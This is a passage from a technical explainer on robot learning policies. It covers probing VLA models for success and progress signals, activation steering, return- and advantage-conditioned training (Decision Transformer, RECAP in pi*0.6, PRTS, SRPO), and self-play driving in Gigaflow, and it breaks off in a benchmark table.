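An accurate probe for success is compatible with three explanations. Success may simply be visible in the camera image, in which case any good vision model would reveal it. The policy may represent success, meaning that learning to act has made its activations more informative about the outcome than ordinary image features. Or the policy may act on an estimate of success, for example by trying a new grasp when the current one is going badly.

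### Predicting the outcome from a single moment

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, used 1,400 runs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, some successful and some failed, with 311,719 frames in total. They gave each frame a target. In a successful run of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, the target at step $t$ is

$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

and in a failed run it is 0 throughout. Take a successful run of 120 steps. At step 19 there are 100 steps to go, so the target is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At step 109 there are 10 to go, and the target is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

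This target equals the return from that step if the discount factor is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given at the last step of a successful episode. A probe that predicts it from a policy's activations therefore estimates something close to a value function. The team calls the signal "value-like" because the estimates at successive steps need not be consistent with one another.

A probe could do well on this target using only the task's difficulty or the time elapsed. To rule out both, the team compared pairs of frames from the same task and timestep whose targets differed by at least 0.2. Some pairs could match a success with a failure, and others a fast success with a slow one. At step 50, for example, the target is 0.75 in a run that takes 80 steps and 0.50 in one that takes 120. Ten probes on π0.5, five for each of two sets of activations, ordered the frames correctly 92% of the time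 on average, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled.

### What ordinary vision models reveal

The matched pairs rule out the task and the timestep as explanations, but two frames from the same timestep can still look quite different. For example, the gripper may be pushing the plate towards its goal in one frame and have missed the plate in the other. Zhang and colleagues ran the matched test only on π0.5, and on only three tasks. But for the basic prediction, they also trained probes on models that are not policies, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.

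The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that a probe explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Source of the features | New runs of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
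| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2 and CLIP come within 0.09 of the best policy, although neither learned to control a robot. Even a random projection, which scrambles its input with random weights, reaches 0.56. The policies' small lead may be partly an artefact, because the table uses the best of several layers for each policy. For π0.5, the best features came from its vision encoder, which processes the image before it reaches the language model or the action expert. These results therefore mostly support the claim that success is visible in the image.

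π0 is an odd exception. The team suggests that training for action generation may have squeezed the information out of it. That would not explain why even π0's vision encoder did worse than a random projection on unseen tasks, so a problem in extracting the features seems at least as likely.

The probes also generalize poorly beyond the settings they were trained in. On another benchmark, RobotWin, a probe on π0.5's vision encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.85 on unseen ones, which is much worse than always predicting the average.

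If the probe measured success at the instructed task, its score should usually fall when the instruction changes to a different task and the image stays the same. The scores changed, but in no consistent direction. The original instruction scored higher in 91% of comparisons for putting the wine bottle on the rack, but in only 9% for opening the top drawer. Across all ten tasks, it scored higher in 54% of comparisons with one random seed and 45% with another. The instruction affects the activations that the probe reads, but the probe does not reliably measure progress towards the instructed goal.

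### Choosing between sampled actions

The team next tested whether the probe could improve π0.5's choices. At each decision, the policy generated 16 action chunks. The software tried the first five actions of each chunk in the simulator, applied the probe to the resulting observation, and reset the simulator to its earlier state. If any chunks completed the task in these trials, the software chose the one with the highest probe score among those. Otherwise, it put the probe score and the simulator's reward on a common scale and chose the chunk with the highest sum.

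The next table shows the success rates, in per cent, of this method, of running the policy normally, and of choosing one of the 16 candidates at random.

| Task | Normal policy | Random choice | Probe-guided choice | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 300 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 35.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 300 |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 150 |

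On the plate task, random choice accounts for 7 of the 17.7 points gained, so the selector itself adds about 10.7 points. This difference and the 8-point gain on the wine rack are both unlikely to be due to chance. The drawer task showed no clear gain, although the selector had beaten random choice by 16 points in a pilot of 50 runs. The team left out two tasks that π0.5 already completed at least 98% of the time, since selection had nothing to improve there.

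The experiment doesn't isolate the probe's effect, because the selector also used the simulator's success test and reward. It lacks a comparison with a selector that had the same simulator information but no probe. How much this matters depends on what the simulator rewards. If it rewards only success, the selector relied on the probe alone until some candidate came within five actions of finishing, and the success test then identified the candidates that succeeded. If it also rewards partial progress, the reward could have guided the earlier choices.

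*RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing among candidate actions without trying them first. It also drew 16 candidates from π0.5 at each decision, but chose among them using only a linear classifier trained on successful and failed runs. On 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects or changed backgrounds, success rose from 44.4% to 58.6%. The candidates differed only in their starting noise, so the ordinary policy, which draws one sample, is equivalent to choosing a candidate at random and serves as the baseline. This is cleaner evidence that information about success can improve a robot's choices. In both experiments, though, separate software chose the actions, so neither shows that π0.5 uses this information when it acts alone.

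### Progress through the task

The amount of the task remaining is a simpler signal than eventual success. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) labelled each moment of a successful demonstration with $1 - t/T$, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten manipulation tasks. A linear probe on the first layer of its language model predicted this label with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

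Changing "pear" to "apple" in the instruction while keeping the image barely changed this probe's output, so the probe was tracking how far along the scene looked. Another probe, at layer 10, was trained to output zero progress whenever the instruction named the wrong object. It distinguished matching from mismatched instructions, but its $R^2$ on ordinary runs was only 0.33. The activations at that layer therefore contain enough information to detect a mismatch between instruction and scene, yet the policy still reached for the original fruit in all 10 runs with a changed instruction.

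There is better evidence that robot training adds information about progress. π0.5 was built from PaliGemma, a vision-language model, so probing both shows roughly what learning to act contributed. Probes could already read progress from PaliGemma, but they did clearly better on π0.5, even before it was fine-tuned on VLABench. They did about as well on π0 as on π0.5, which is another reason to doubt that action training removes this information.

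Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, put numbers on the comparison with PaliGemma. On successful runs, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 with π0.5's activations and 0.69 with PaliGemma's. They also used the probes to detect failures, by comparing the progress a probe reads with what is normal at that time:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's estimate of the fraction remaining, and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the fraction remaining at step 60 should be 0.4. If the probe estimates 0.7, the robot is 0.3 behind.

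Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor scored the failed run higher 93% of the time with π0.5's activations and 88% with PaliGemma's. Elapsed time alone could account for part of this, because the term in brackets keeps falling in a run that goes on too long, regardless of the probe's output. But this effect is the same for both models, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. The difference supports the claim that π0.5 represents some information about progress beyond what its original image and language features provide.

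On a real robot arm, the monitor's average score for telling failing moments from successful ones was 0.78 across six tasks, where 0.5 is chance. For pouring coffee beans, the score was 0.26. A spilled bean takes up very little of the image, and the researchers suggest that the policy's activations may hardly change when one falls. The monitor apparently depends a good deal on what the camera shows clearly.

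### Changing the signal inside the policy

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj and colleagues) tested whether π0.5 acts on the progress signal by shifting its first-layer activations so that the probe read an extra 20% of progress. The resulting actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. This is only weak evidence against the policy using progress, because probes at the later layers showed no change either, so the edit had apparently faded before it could affect a progress signal there.

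Edits to the action expert have had large effects. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* fits a matrix $C$ to activations from successful and failed runs. It preserves directions in which successful runs vary a lot and failed runs do not, and shrinks the others. While the policy runs, the method replaces each activation $h$ at one layer with

$$h' = \big[(1-\beta)\,I + \beta\, C\big]\,h$$

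where $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. On ten long LIBERO tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%. The researchers used an early training checkpoint, since the fully trained policy failed too rarely to supply examples. Adding a single steering vector computed from successful and failed runs reached only 47%.

Lei and colleagues did improve a fully trained π0.5 by steering it along single directions. They trained linear classifiers to separate successful from failing moments, then added each classifier's coefficients to the action expert's activations as a steering vector. Across the same 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks, success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. On two real-world tasks, removing a memory module and unplugging a USB connector, success rose from 18 of 100 runs to 38 of 100.

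So these directions influence what the robot does. If they carried the policy's estimate of its own success, one would expect a push towards "success" to have a similar effect in every task. But Lei and colleagues chose which way to push in each task by trial. In 6 of the 15 tasks, they ended up pushing towards the side that the classifier associates with failure, and the robot did better in 5 of those 6. For example, its success rate at putting the milk in the basket rose from 19% to 73%.

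The directions may instead represent particular choices that happen to separate good runs from bad ones in a given task. When the soup and the butter were swapped, π0.5 often picked up the butter, and steering mostly corrected this. In another scene, where the robot's usual mistake was to take the salad dressing, the same vector made it worse at fetching the soup. Both results are consistent with a vector that encodes "soup rather than butter".

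None of these experiments shows a policy acting on an estimate of its own success. Better evidence would be a direction in the policy's activations that tracks success across many tasks, along with a test showing that reducing the activation along that direction during a good grasp makes the arm let go and try again.

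## Reward as an input to the policy: Decision Transformer and π*0.6

Imitation may or may not teach a policy to act on an estimate of its own success, but designers can add a signal of success to the policy's input. They record the outcome of each training episode, give it to the policy along with the observation, and set this input to a good outcome when the robot runs. In the methods described so far, reward affected the policy only through $w$, the weight on each training example. Here every example can have the same weight, because the goal input contains the information about reward.

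### Prompting with a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots. The network learned only from these recordings and could not try out actions during training, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. For each moment in a recording, the software adds up the rewards still to come, without a discount. This sum is the return-to-go, $\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$, and the recording becomes a sequence with three entries for each step, in this order:

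$$\tau = \big(\hat R_t,\; s_t,\; a_t\big)_{t=1,\dots,T}$$

The network receives the last $K$ steps of this sequence and learns to predict each action from everything before it. For actions chosen from a fixed list, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat R_t, s_t\big)\Big]$$

and for continuous actions it is the squared error. This is behaviour cloning with one extra input.

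When the agent plays, nobody knows the true return-to-go, so the operator supplies a desired one. After each step, the software subtracts the reward just received:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

In a game that gives one point per coin, an operator might ask for 5 points. Once the agent has collected two coins, the input drops to 3. If the agent collects none, the input stays at 5 as time runs out, and the recordings may contain very few examples of such a high request with so little time left.

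Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the task of finding the shortest path through a network of nodes, where each step gives a reward of −1. They trained the model only on random walks. When they conditioned it on the highest possible return from each node, it produced shortest paths, although the training data contained no expert demonstrations.

Earlier forms of the idea include Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019). *RvS* (2021) places such methods in a common framework, where the requested outcome can be either a return or a state to reach.

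The next table compares three methods on four Atari games: Decision Transformer, cloning, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns action-values from recordings. The recordings contained 500,000 steps, 1% of a larger dataset. A score of 100 matches a professional player's score, and 0 matches random play.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning the best 10% | Cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
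| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Each Decision Transformer score averages only three training runs, and those for Breakout varied widely, but the comparison with cloning the best 10% of recordings is still informative. On the simulated robots, which had more data, the two methods had almost the same average score, 56.1 and 56.7. Asking for a high return therefore works about as well as filtering when good recordings are plentiful. When they are scarce, a network that also learns from poor recordings does better.

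Within each task, requesting a higher return led the same trained network to achieve a higher return. In Pong and two of the simulated running tasks, the achieved returns almost matched the requested ones.

### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between a gamble, which gives a return of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and a safe action, which always gives 5. In the recordings, the agent chose each option half the time. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles, and its average return is 1. More data doesn't help, because the policy has already learned correctly which action led to a return of 10 in the recordings.

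Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, a policy asked for return $R$ becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, meaning whoever or whatever made the recordings. In the example, the gamble's probability is $0.5 \times 0.1/0.05 = 1$.

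Asking for 5 would have selected the safe action, but *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where even the right request fails. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the gambles sometimes gives 1 too, but averages −2.5. A third of the recordings with a reward of 1 came from this gamble, so a policy asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages $\tfrac13(-2.5) + \tfrac23(1) \approx -0.17$.

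In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, no requested return makes the policy choose the good action reliably. The only possible returns are 0 for failure and 1 for success, as in a robot task. Suppose, for illustration, that a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action then accounts for the same number of successes, so a policy asked for success chooses each one half the time and succeeds in 50% of runs. That is better than the 18% success rate in the recordings but far below the good action's 90%. Even when the policy is asked for success, its choice still depends on how often each action was recorded, which puts a rare good action at a disadvantage.

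Paster and colleagues prove which outcomes a policy of this kind can reliably achieve. Knowing the outcome must not change the predicted response of the world to the agent's actions:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, \text{outcome})$$

A return of 10 fails this condition because the gamble wins in every run that returned 10, although it normally wins only one time in ten.

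Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return with an average that excludes luck. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Its training encourages clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises any that help predict how the world responds. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster, which the policy receives as input. In the first example, the gambles would form one cluster with an average of 1 and the safe choices another with an average of 5. The highest average that can be requested is then 5, and requesting it selects the safe action.

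Scores on the following three tasks, which all involve chance, are scaled so that the best possible average is 1. ESPER scored 1.0 in Paster and colleagues' gambling game, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. In the same order, ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57, and CQL scored 1.0, 0.61 and 0.70.

Chance matters less in the tasks that Chen and colleagues used. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, if the software updates the request as Decision Transformer does, the shortfall between the requested and the achieved return is at most

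$$\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\Big)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the highest probability that an action does not have its usual result, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If actions always have their usual results, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the policy earns exactly the requested return. In the first gamble, rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The bound is then 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall cannot exceed 1.

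The requested return must also occur in the recordings. Suppose one recording reaches a doorway quickly and then wanders, while another reaches the same doorway slowly and then goes straight to the goal. A method that learns values step by step can join the two good halves, which is called stitching. Return conditioning generally can't, because no single run earned the high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which any requested return that produces better behaviour than the recordings matches at most $10^{-H/2}$ of the runs, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is one run in ten billion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the inability to stitch the central limitation of return conditioning.

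Labelling whole runs helps when the reward comes long after the decisive action. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later. After training on 1,000 random runs, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and CQL 13.1%.

Later methods mostly changed the information the policy receives. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), some versions add a demonstration of the task, and others use future states or further statistics of the run. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several returns at once, so an operator can set a target for each. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) cites ACT, a method that replaces the return with an advantage. Physical Intelligence built its robot policy π*0.6 on a simplified form of that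 idea.

### How RECAP labels actions

*π*0.6* introduced the training method RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") in November 2025, and a revised version of the paper followed at a robotics conference in July 2026. RECAP adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input.

To produce these labels, people first judge whether each episode succeeded. The reward is −1 at every step except the last, where it is 0 if the episode succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. In a successful episode, the return from any step is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

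A separate network with a 670-million-parameter language model then learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and assigns a probability to each, and the average of this distribution is the value $V(o_t)$. Once robot runs are available, the software estimates the advantage of the action at step $t$ as

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t), \qquad N = 50$$

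Suppose the value network predicts 400 more steps. If it predicts 320 more after the robot has taken 50 steps, the robot has saved 30 steps, and the estimate is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the network then predicts 450 more, the estimate is −100.

An action gets the positive label if its estimate exceeds a threshold set for each task. The team usually chose this threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own runs was positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team labelled only about 10% positive, because the policy already succeeded often but was slow.

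The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, each with its label. The label comes after the written subtask and before the actions in the input, so it affects only the predicted actions. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it. When the robot runs, the software always supplies the positive label, so the value network is no longer needed.

With $I$ for the positive label, the result follows the same formula as return conditioning:

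$$\pi(a \mid I, o, g) = \pi(a \mid o, g)\,\frac{p(I \mid a, o, g)}{p(I \mid o, g)}$$

The software can also amplify the difference between the predictions with and without the label. The team found that amplifying it strongly made the robot's movements too aggressive, so they mostly adjusted the threshold instead.

RECAP first applies these labels to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The team then fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive. Next, the robot attempts the task by itself, and in some runs an operator takes over to correct a mistake. Corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value network predicts. The team then retrains both networks on the enlarged dataset, and can repeat the cycle. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained networks, which the team found helped prevent drift.

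### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The team tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The baseline was the same policy fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. The last column of the table gives the change in throughput, the number of successful runs per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous runs collected | Runs with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
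| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none | up about 50% over two rounds |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round | fell in round one, doubled in round two |

The failure rate roughly halved for the varied laundry and the espresso. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded new items for more than two hours in a home it had not seen before.

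To check whether the labels were responsible, the team trained on the same T-shirt data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, the method with $w = \exp(A)$, succeeded reasonably often but produced slower policies. A version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, was stable only with very small updates and performed poorly. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the baseline. This is good evidence that training with the labels makes good use of mixed data, at least on this task. However, PPO was at a disadvantage because it normally learns from fresh runs and here had to reuse stored ones.

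The conference version of *π*0.6* adds a test of whether training on the robot's own runs helps. A policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections folded T-shirts and shorts less well than one that also learned from autonomous runs. Operators can correct large mistakes, but they can hardly show a robot how to work faster when it is already nearly as fast as they are.

Another experiment targeted one fault in the baseline, which often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from autonomous practice alone, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous runs and 658 with human corrections. The result shows that a new definition of success can change a specific behaviour,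 but it is weaker evidence that the robot can do this without human help.

The company that developed the policy reported all these results, and human raters judged success. The company tested the robot in the same settings where it had practised, so the results are evidence of improvement at a practised job but tell us little about whether that improvement would transfer to new ones.

### How much luck the advantage removes

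An advantage compares an action with the average for its situation, so it should not reward luck. Whether it rewards luck in practice depends on how the software estimates it. In the gambling example, the value before the choice is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3$. The table compares the true advantage with an estimate that subtracts this value from the return of a single run.

| Recorded run | Share of data | Return | Return minus value | True advantage |
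|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, wins | 5% | 10 | +7 | −2 |
| Gamble, loses | 45% | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Safe action | 50% | 5 | +2 | +2 |

With true advantages, only the safe action gets the positive label. With the single-run estimate and a threshold of 0, winning gambles get it too. A policy conditioned on the positive label then gambles in 5 of every 55 cases and averages a return of about 4.6, which is much better than conditioning on a return of 10, though not perfect. If the designer raises the threshold to 3, only winning gambles get the positive label. The policy then goes back to always gambling and averages 1, which is lower than the average return in the recordings.

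RECAP uses a single-run estimate during pretraining because it needs only one value-network prediction per example. The risk is limited there because the data consists of human demonstrations and the reward depends only on success and speed, so no run can earn a very large reward by chance. Later training uses the 50-step estimate, which removes some of the luck. If the gamble takes more than 50 steps to settle, the value network evaluates a state where the outcome is still unknown. A well-trained network will predict the average of 1, so the estimate is $1 - 3 = -2$ whether the gamble later wins or loses. If the gamble is settled within the 50 steps, the later value already includes the outcome, and a lucky win still gets the positive label.

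The arms take 50 commands per second, so if each step is one command, the window lasts one second. The robot should get no credit for a badly stacked box that happens to stay up for the next minute, provided the camera shows the problem and the value network detects it. But a careless grasp that happens to hold can still be labelled positive.

A strict threshold makes this worse. Suppose a hasty grasp saves 40 steps one time in five and loses 60 otherwise, while a careful grasp always saves 10. With a threshold of 20, only the lucky hasty grasps are labelled positive, even though hasty grasps lose 40 steps on average. RECAP's formula favours actions that often clear the threshold, even if other actions have a better average. The method's mathematical guarantee of improvement assumes that a higher true advantage makes the positive label more likely, and noisy estimates can violate that assumption.

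The experiments show no sign of serious harm from this. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% of the data was positive, yet the success rate exceeded 90% after the first round and throughput kept rising. But none of the tasks was designed to reward risky shortcuts, so the results don't show how RECAP would handle a task that was.

Advantages also ease the stitching problem. Return conditioning gives every action in a failed run a low return, even if the robot worked well until the last minute. RECAP labels each action individually, so it can learn from the good part of a failed run and reject the slow part of a successful one. The value network estimates what the robots and operators in the data would achieve, not what the best policy could, so each round can improve on past behaviour only by a limited amount, but the improvements can accumulate over repeated rounds.

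### What the policy stores

The policy in π*0.6 receives the word "positive" or "negative" rather than a numerical reward or advantage. The meaning of these words comes entirely from their use in training. If the software had swapped them throughout, the policy could have fitted the data equally well, but operators would have had to use "negative" to get good actions. Training requires the network to store an association between each label and the movements that were given that label.

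The label is the same for folding shirts and making espresso, so the instruction selects the task and the label selects better ways of doing it. For the orange T-shirt, "better" came to include an upward-facing collar because people had marked other results as failures. If they later preferred the collar facing down, they would have to mark the runs again and retrain, because they couldn't communicate the new preference with the label.

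Decision Transformer stores a similar association, with numbers in place of words. Unlike π*0.6, it still needs rewards while it runs, because the software subtracts them from the requested total. Changing the scoring rules after training would change the numbers the network receives, but not the actions it learned to associate with each number.

In RECAP, the value network estimates success. In the team's illustrations, its output drops when a robot arm crumples a folded shirt or tips over a water filter. The policy may also represent how well a run is going, as policies trained by imitation do to some extent, but its training loss does not require it to.

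Chen and colleagues trained a version of Decision Transformer to predict the return as well as the action in the task with the key and the door, and found that it could learn both. Its predicted chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key or reached the door, and its attention concentrated on those moments.

A simple experiment could measure how much the label contributes to π*0.6's performance by running the same trained policy from the same starting positions with the positive label, the negative label and no label. If it worked equally well in all three cases, the gain would have come from the additional data. The main comparisons in both versions change the data or the training method, so it is hard to isolate the label's effect when the robot runs.

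### Reachability and progress as training signals

RECAP requires success labels and a second network. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids both by estimating how close an action brings the robot to the goal in the instruction. Its VLA computes a vector $\phi$ for the current observation and action and a vector $\psi$ for the instruction. The product $\psi^\top \phi$ should be high when the action belongs to the instructed task and the task is nearly complete.

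Training teaches this by contrast. Each batch mixes moments from many tasks, and for instruction $i$ the loss is

$$L_i = -\sum_{j \in S(i)} q_{ij} \log \frac{\exp(\psi_i^\top \phi_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\psi_i^\top \phi_k)}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{\gamma^{T_j - t_j}}{\sum_{j' \in S(i)} \gamma^{T_{j'} - t_{j'}}}$$

where $S(i)$ contains the moments from the same task and $T_j - t_j$ is the number of steps left in the demonstration. Suppose that two moments come from demonstrations of putting the bowl on the stove, one with 10 steps left and one with 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their weights are 0.71 and 0.29, so the loss is lowest when the later moment matches the instruction more closely. Moments from other tasks appear only in the denominator, which pushes their match down. A companion loss works in the other direction and trains the network to pick the right instruction for each moment.

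This signal is easy to obtain because it comes from the timing of the demonstrations. But it assumes that every demonstration ends in success, so a recorded failure would count as progress until it ended. Because PRTS learns from how long demonstrators took, it also has little direct evidence about which actions make a task fail.

PRTS does not give the estimate to the policy as an input. The extra tokens that compute the two vectors are hidden from the tokens that predict actions, so the estimate can influence movements only by changing the weights that both sets of tokens share. An operator therefore can't ask for a better outcome, which RECAP allows. The team reports state-of-the-art results on several simulated benchmarks and 14 real tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks and new instructions. Attributing those gains to the contrastive loss would require comparing PRTS with the same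 network trained on the same data without that loss.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, return to reinforcement learning, where reward affects only the training weights. Many VLA methods of this type give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, so all failures look equally bad. SRPO instead measures how closely a failed attempt resembles the policy's own successes. A video model pretrained on robot footage turns each attempt into a vector, and the software groups the successful ones into clusters. A failed attempt then earns a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer its vector is to the nearest cluster. The advantage compares each reward $g_i$ with the rest of the group:

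$$\hat A_i = \frac{g_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose one attempt succeeds and three fail with rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the best failure gets a positive advantage of about 0.3, and training makes its actions more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, all three failures would have had the same negative advantage.

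Fei and colleagues started from a version of OpenVLA trained on one demonstration per task. 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised its average success rate on the four LIBERO suites from 48.9% to 99.2%. The same model trained on all the demonstrations reached 91.0%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes lighting, camera angles, wording and other conditions, the success rate rose from 19.4% to 59.6%, but it was only 17.1% when camera angles changed.

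The SRPO paper describes this as learning without extra supervision, but the simulator still checked whether each attempt succeeded, and the result determined which attempts served as models. Methods with a plain 1 or 0 reward had already reached as much as 98.0% on LIBERO, so the benchmark leaves little room for a higher final score. SRPO also rewards failed attempts by how closely they resemble successful ones, and an attempt can look much like a success while missing the one step that matters. Training could reinforce such an attempt for a while, but it can't earn the full reward unless it passes the simulator's test.

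## Reward weights as an input: self-play driving policies

Decision Transformer and π*0.6 take a request for a good result as input, but training fixes what counts as good. Driving policies trained in the simulator Gigaflow take part of the definition of "good" as input. Each vehicle gets a list of numbers that set how much collisions, running red lights and harsh turns count in its reward, and a single network learns to drive under all these settings.

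### One network for every driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained such a policy at Apple through self-play (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Every moving road user in the simulator runs the policy being trained, so the surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and the experience of nearly all of them is used to train the same network.

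The policy is $\pi(a \mid W, S, A, C)$, where $W$ is the map with its traffic lights, $S$ is the vehicle's own state, and $A$ contains the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The conditioning $C$ includes the vehicle's handling and its reward coefficients, which the simulator draws at random for each vehicle at the start of a run. The nine reward terms cover reaching waypoints and the destination, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, moving forward, reversing, red lights and time.

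If $r_j$ is one of these terms and $c_j$ is its coefficient, the training objective is roughly

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o,\, c)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_j c_j\, r_{j,t}\Big]$$

This leaves out a few parameters that enter in other ways, such as how close a vehicle must get to a waypoint. The coefficients scale the rewards, and so the advantages that weight each training example. They are also an input to the network, which lets it learn to creep through a junction when the collision coefficient is high and push through when it is low. Without that input, the network could at best learn a single driving style suited to the average coefficients.

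A vehicle receives its own coefficients but not those of the others, so it can't know whether the car ahead will stop at a red light. To make traffic even less predictable, the team made up to 5% of vehicles occasionally blind to others and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. They left these vehicles' runs out of the training data, so the policy learned to cope with such drivers without imitating them.

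The team ran the trained policy with 200 random settings of the coefficients in scenes from real cities and compared the paths to see which coefficients affected them most. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close the vehicle had to get to its goal. When the weight on facing the direction of the lane was low, the vehicle would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

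All road users in Gigaflow share one model of movement, so a pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play system, gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, rewards and ways of choosing goals.

### Training without human driving data

The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than 10 days on a single machine with eight GPUs. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000. The policy trained on 128 distorted versions of eight artificial maps, without any recordings of human drivers.

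Most of this driving was uneventful. On an empty straight road, the value network predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and the example barely changes the policy. The team therefore discarded every step whose absolute advantage was below 1% of a running estimate of the maximum. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled training speed.

The team tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA is a simulator with long routes and staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from short scenes recorded in real traffic. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the Waymax score is the team's own summary of several measures.

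| Test | Best earlier system | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
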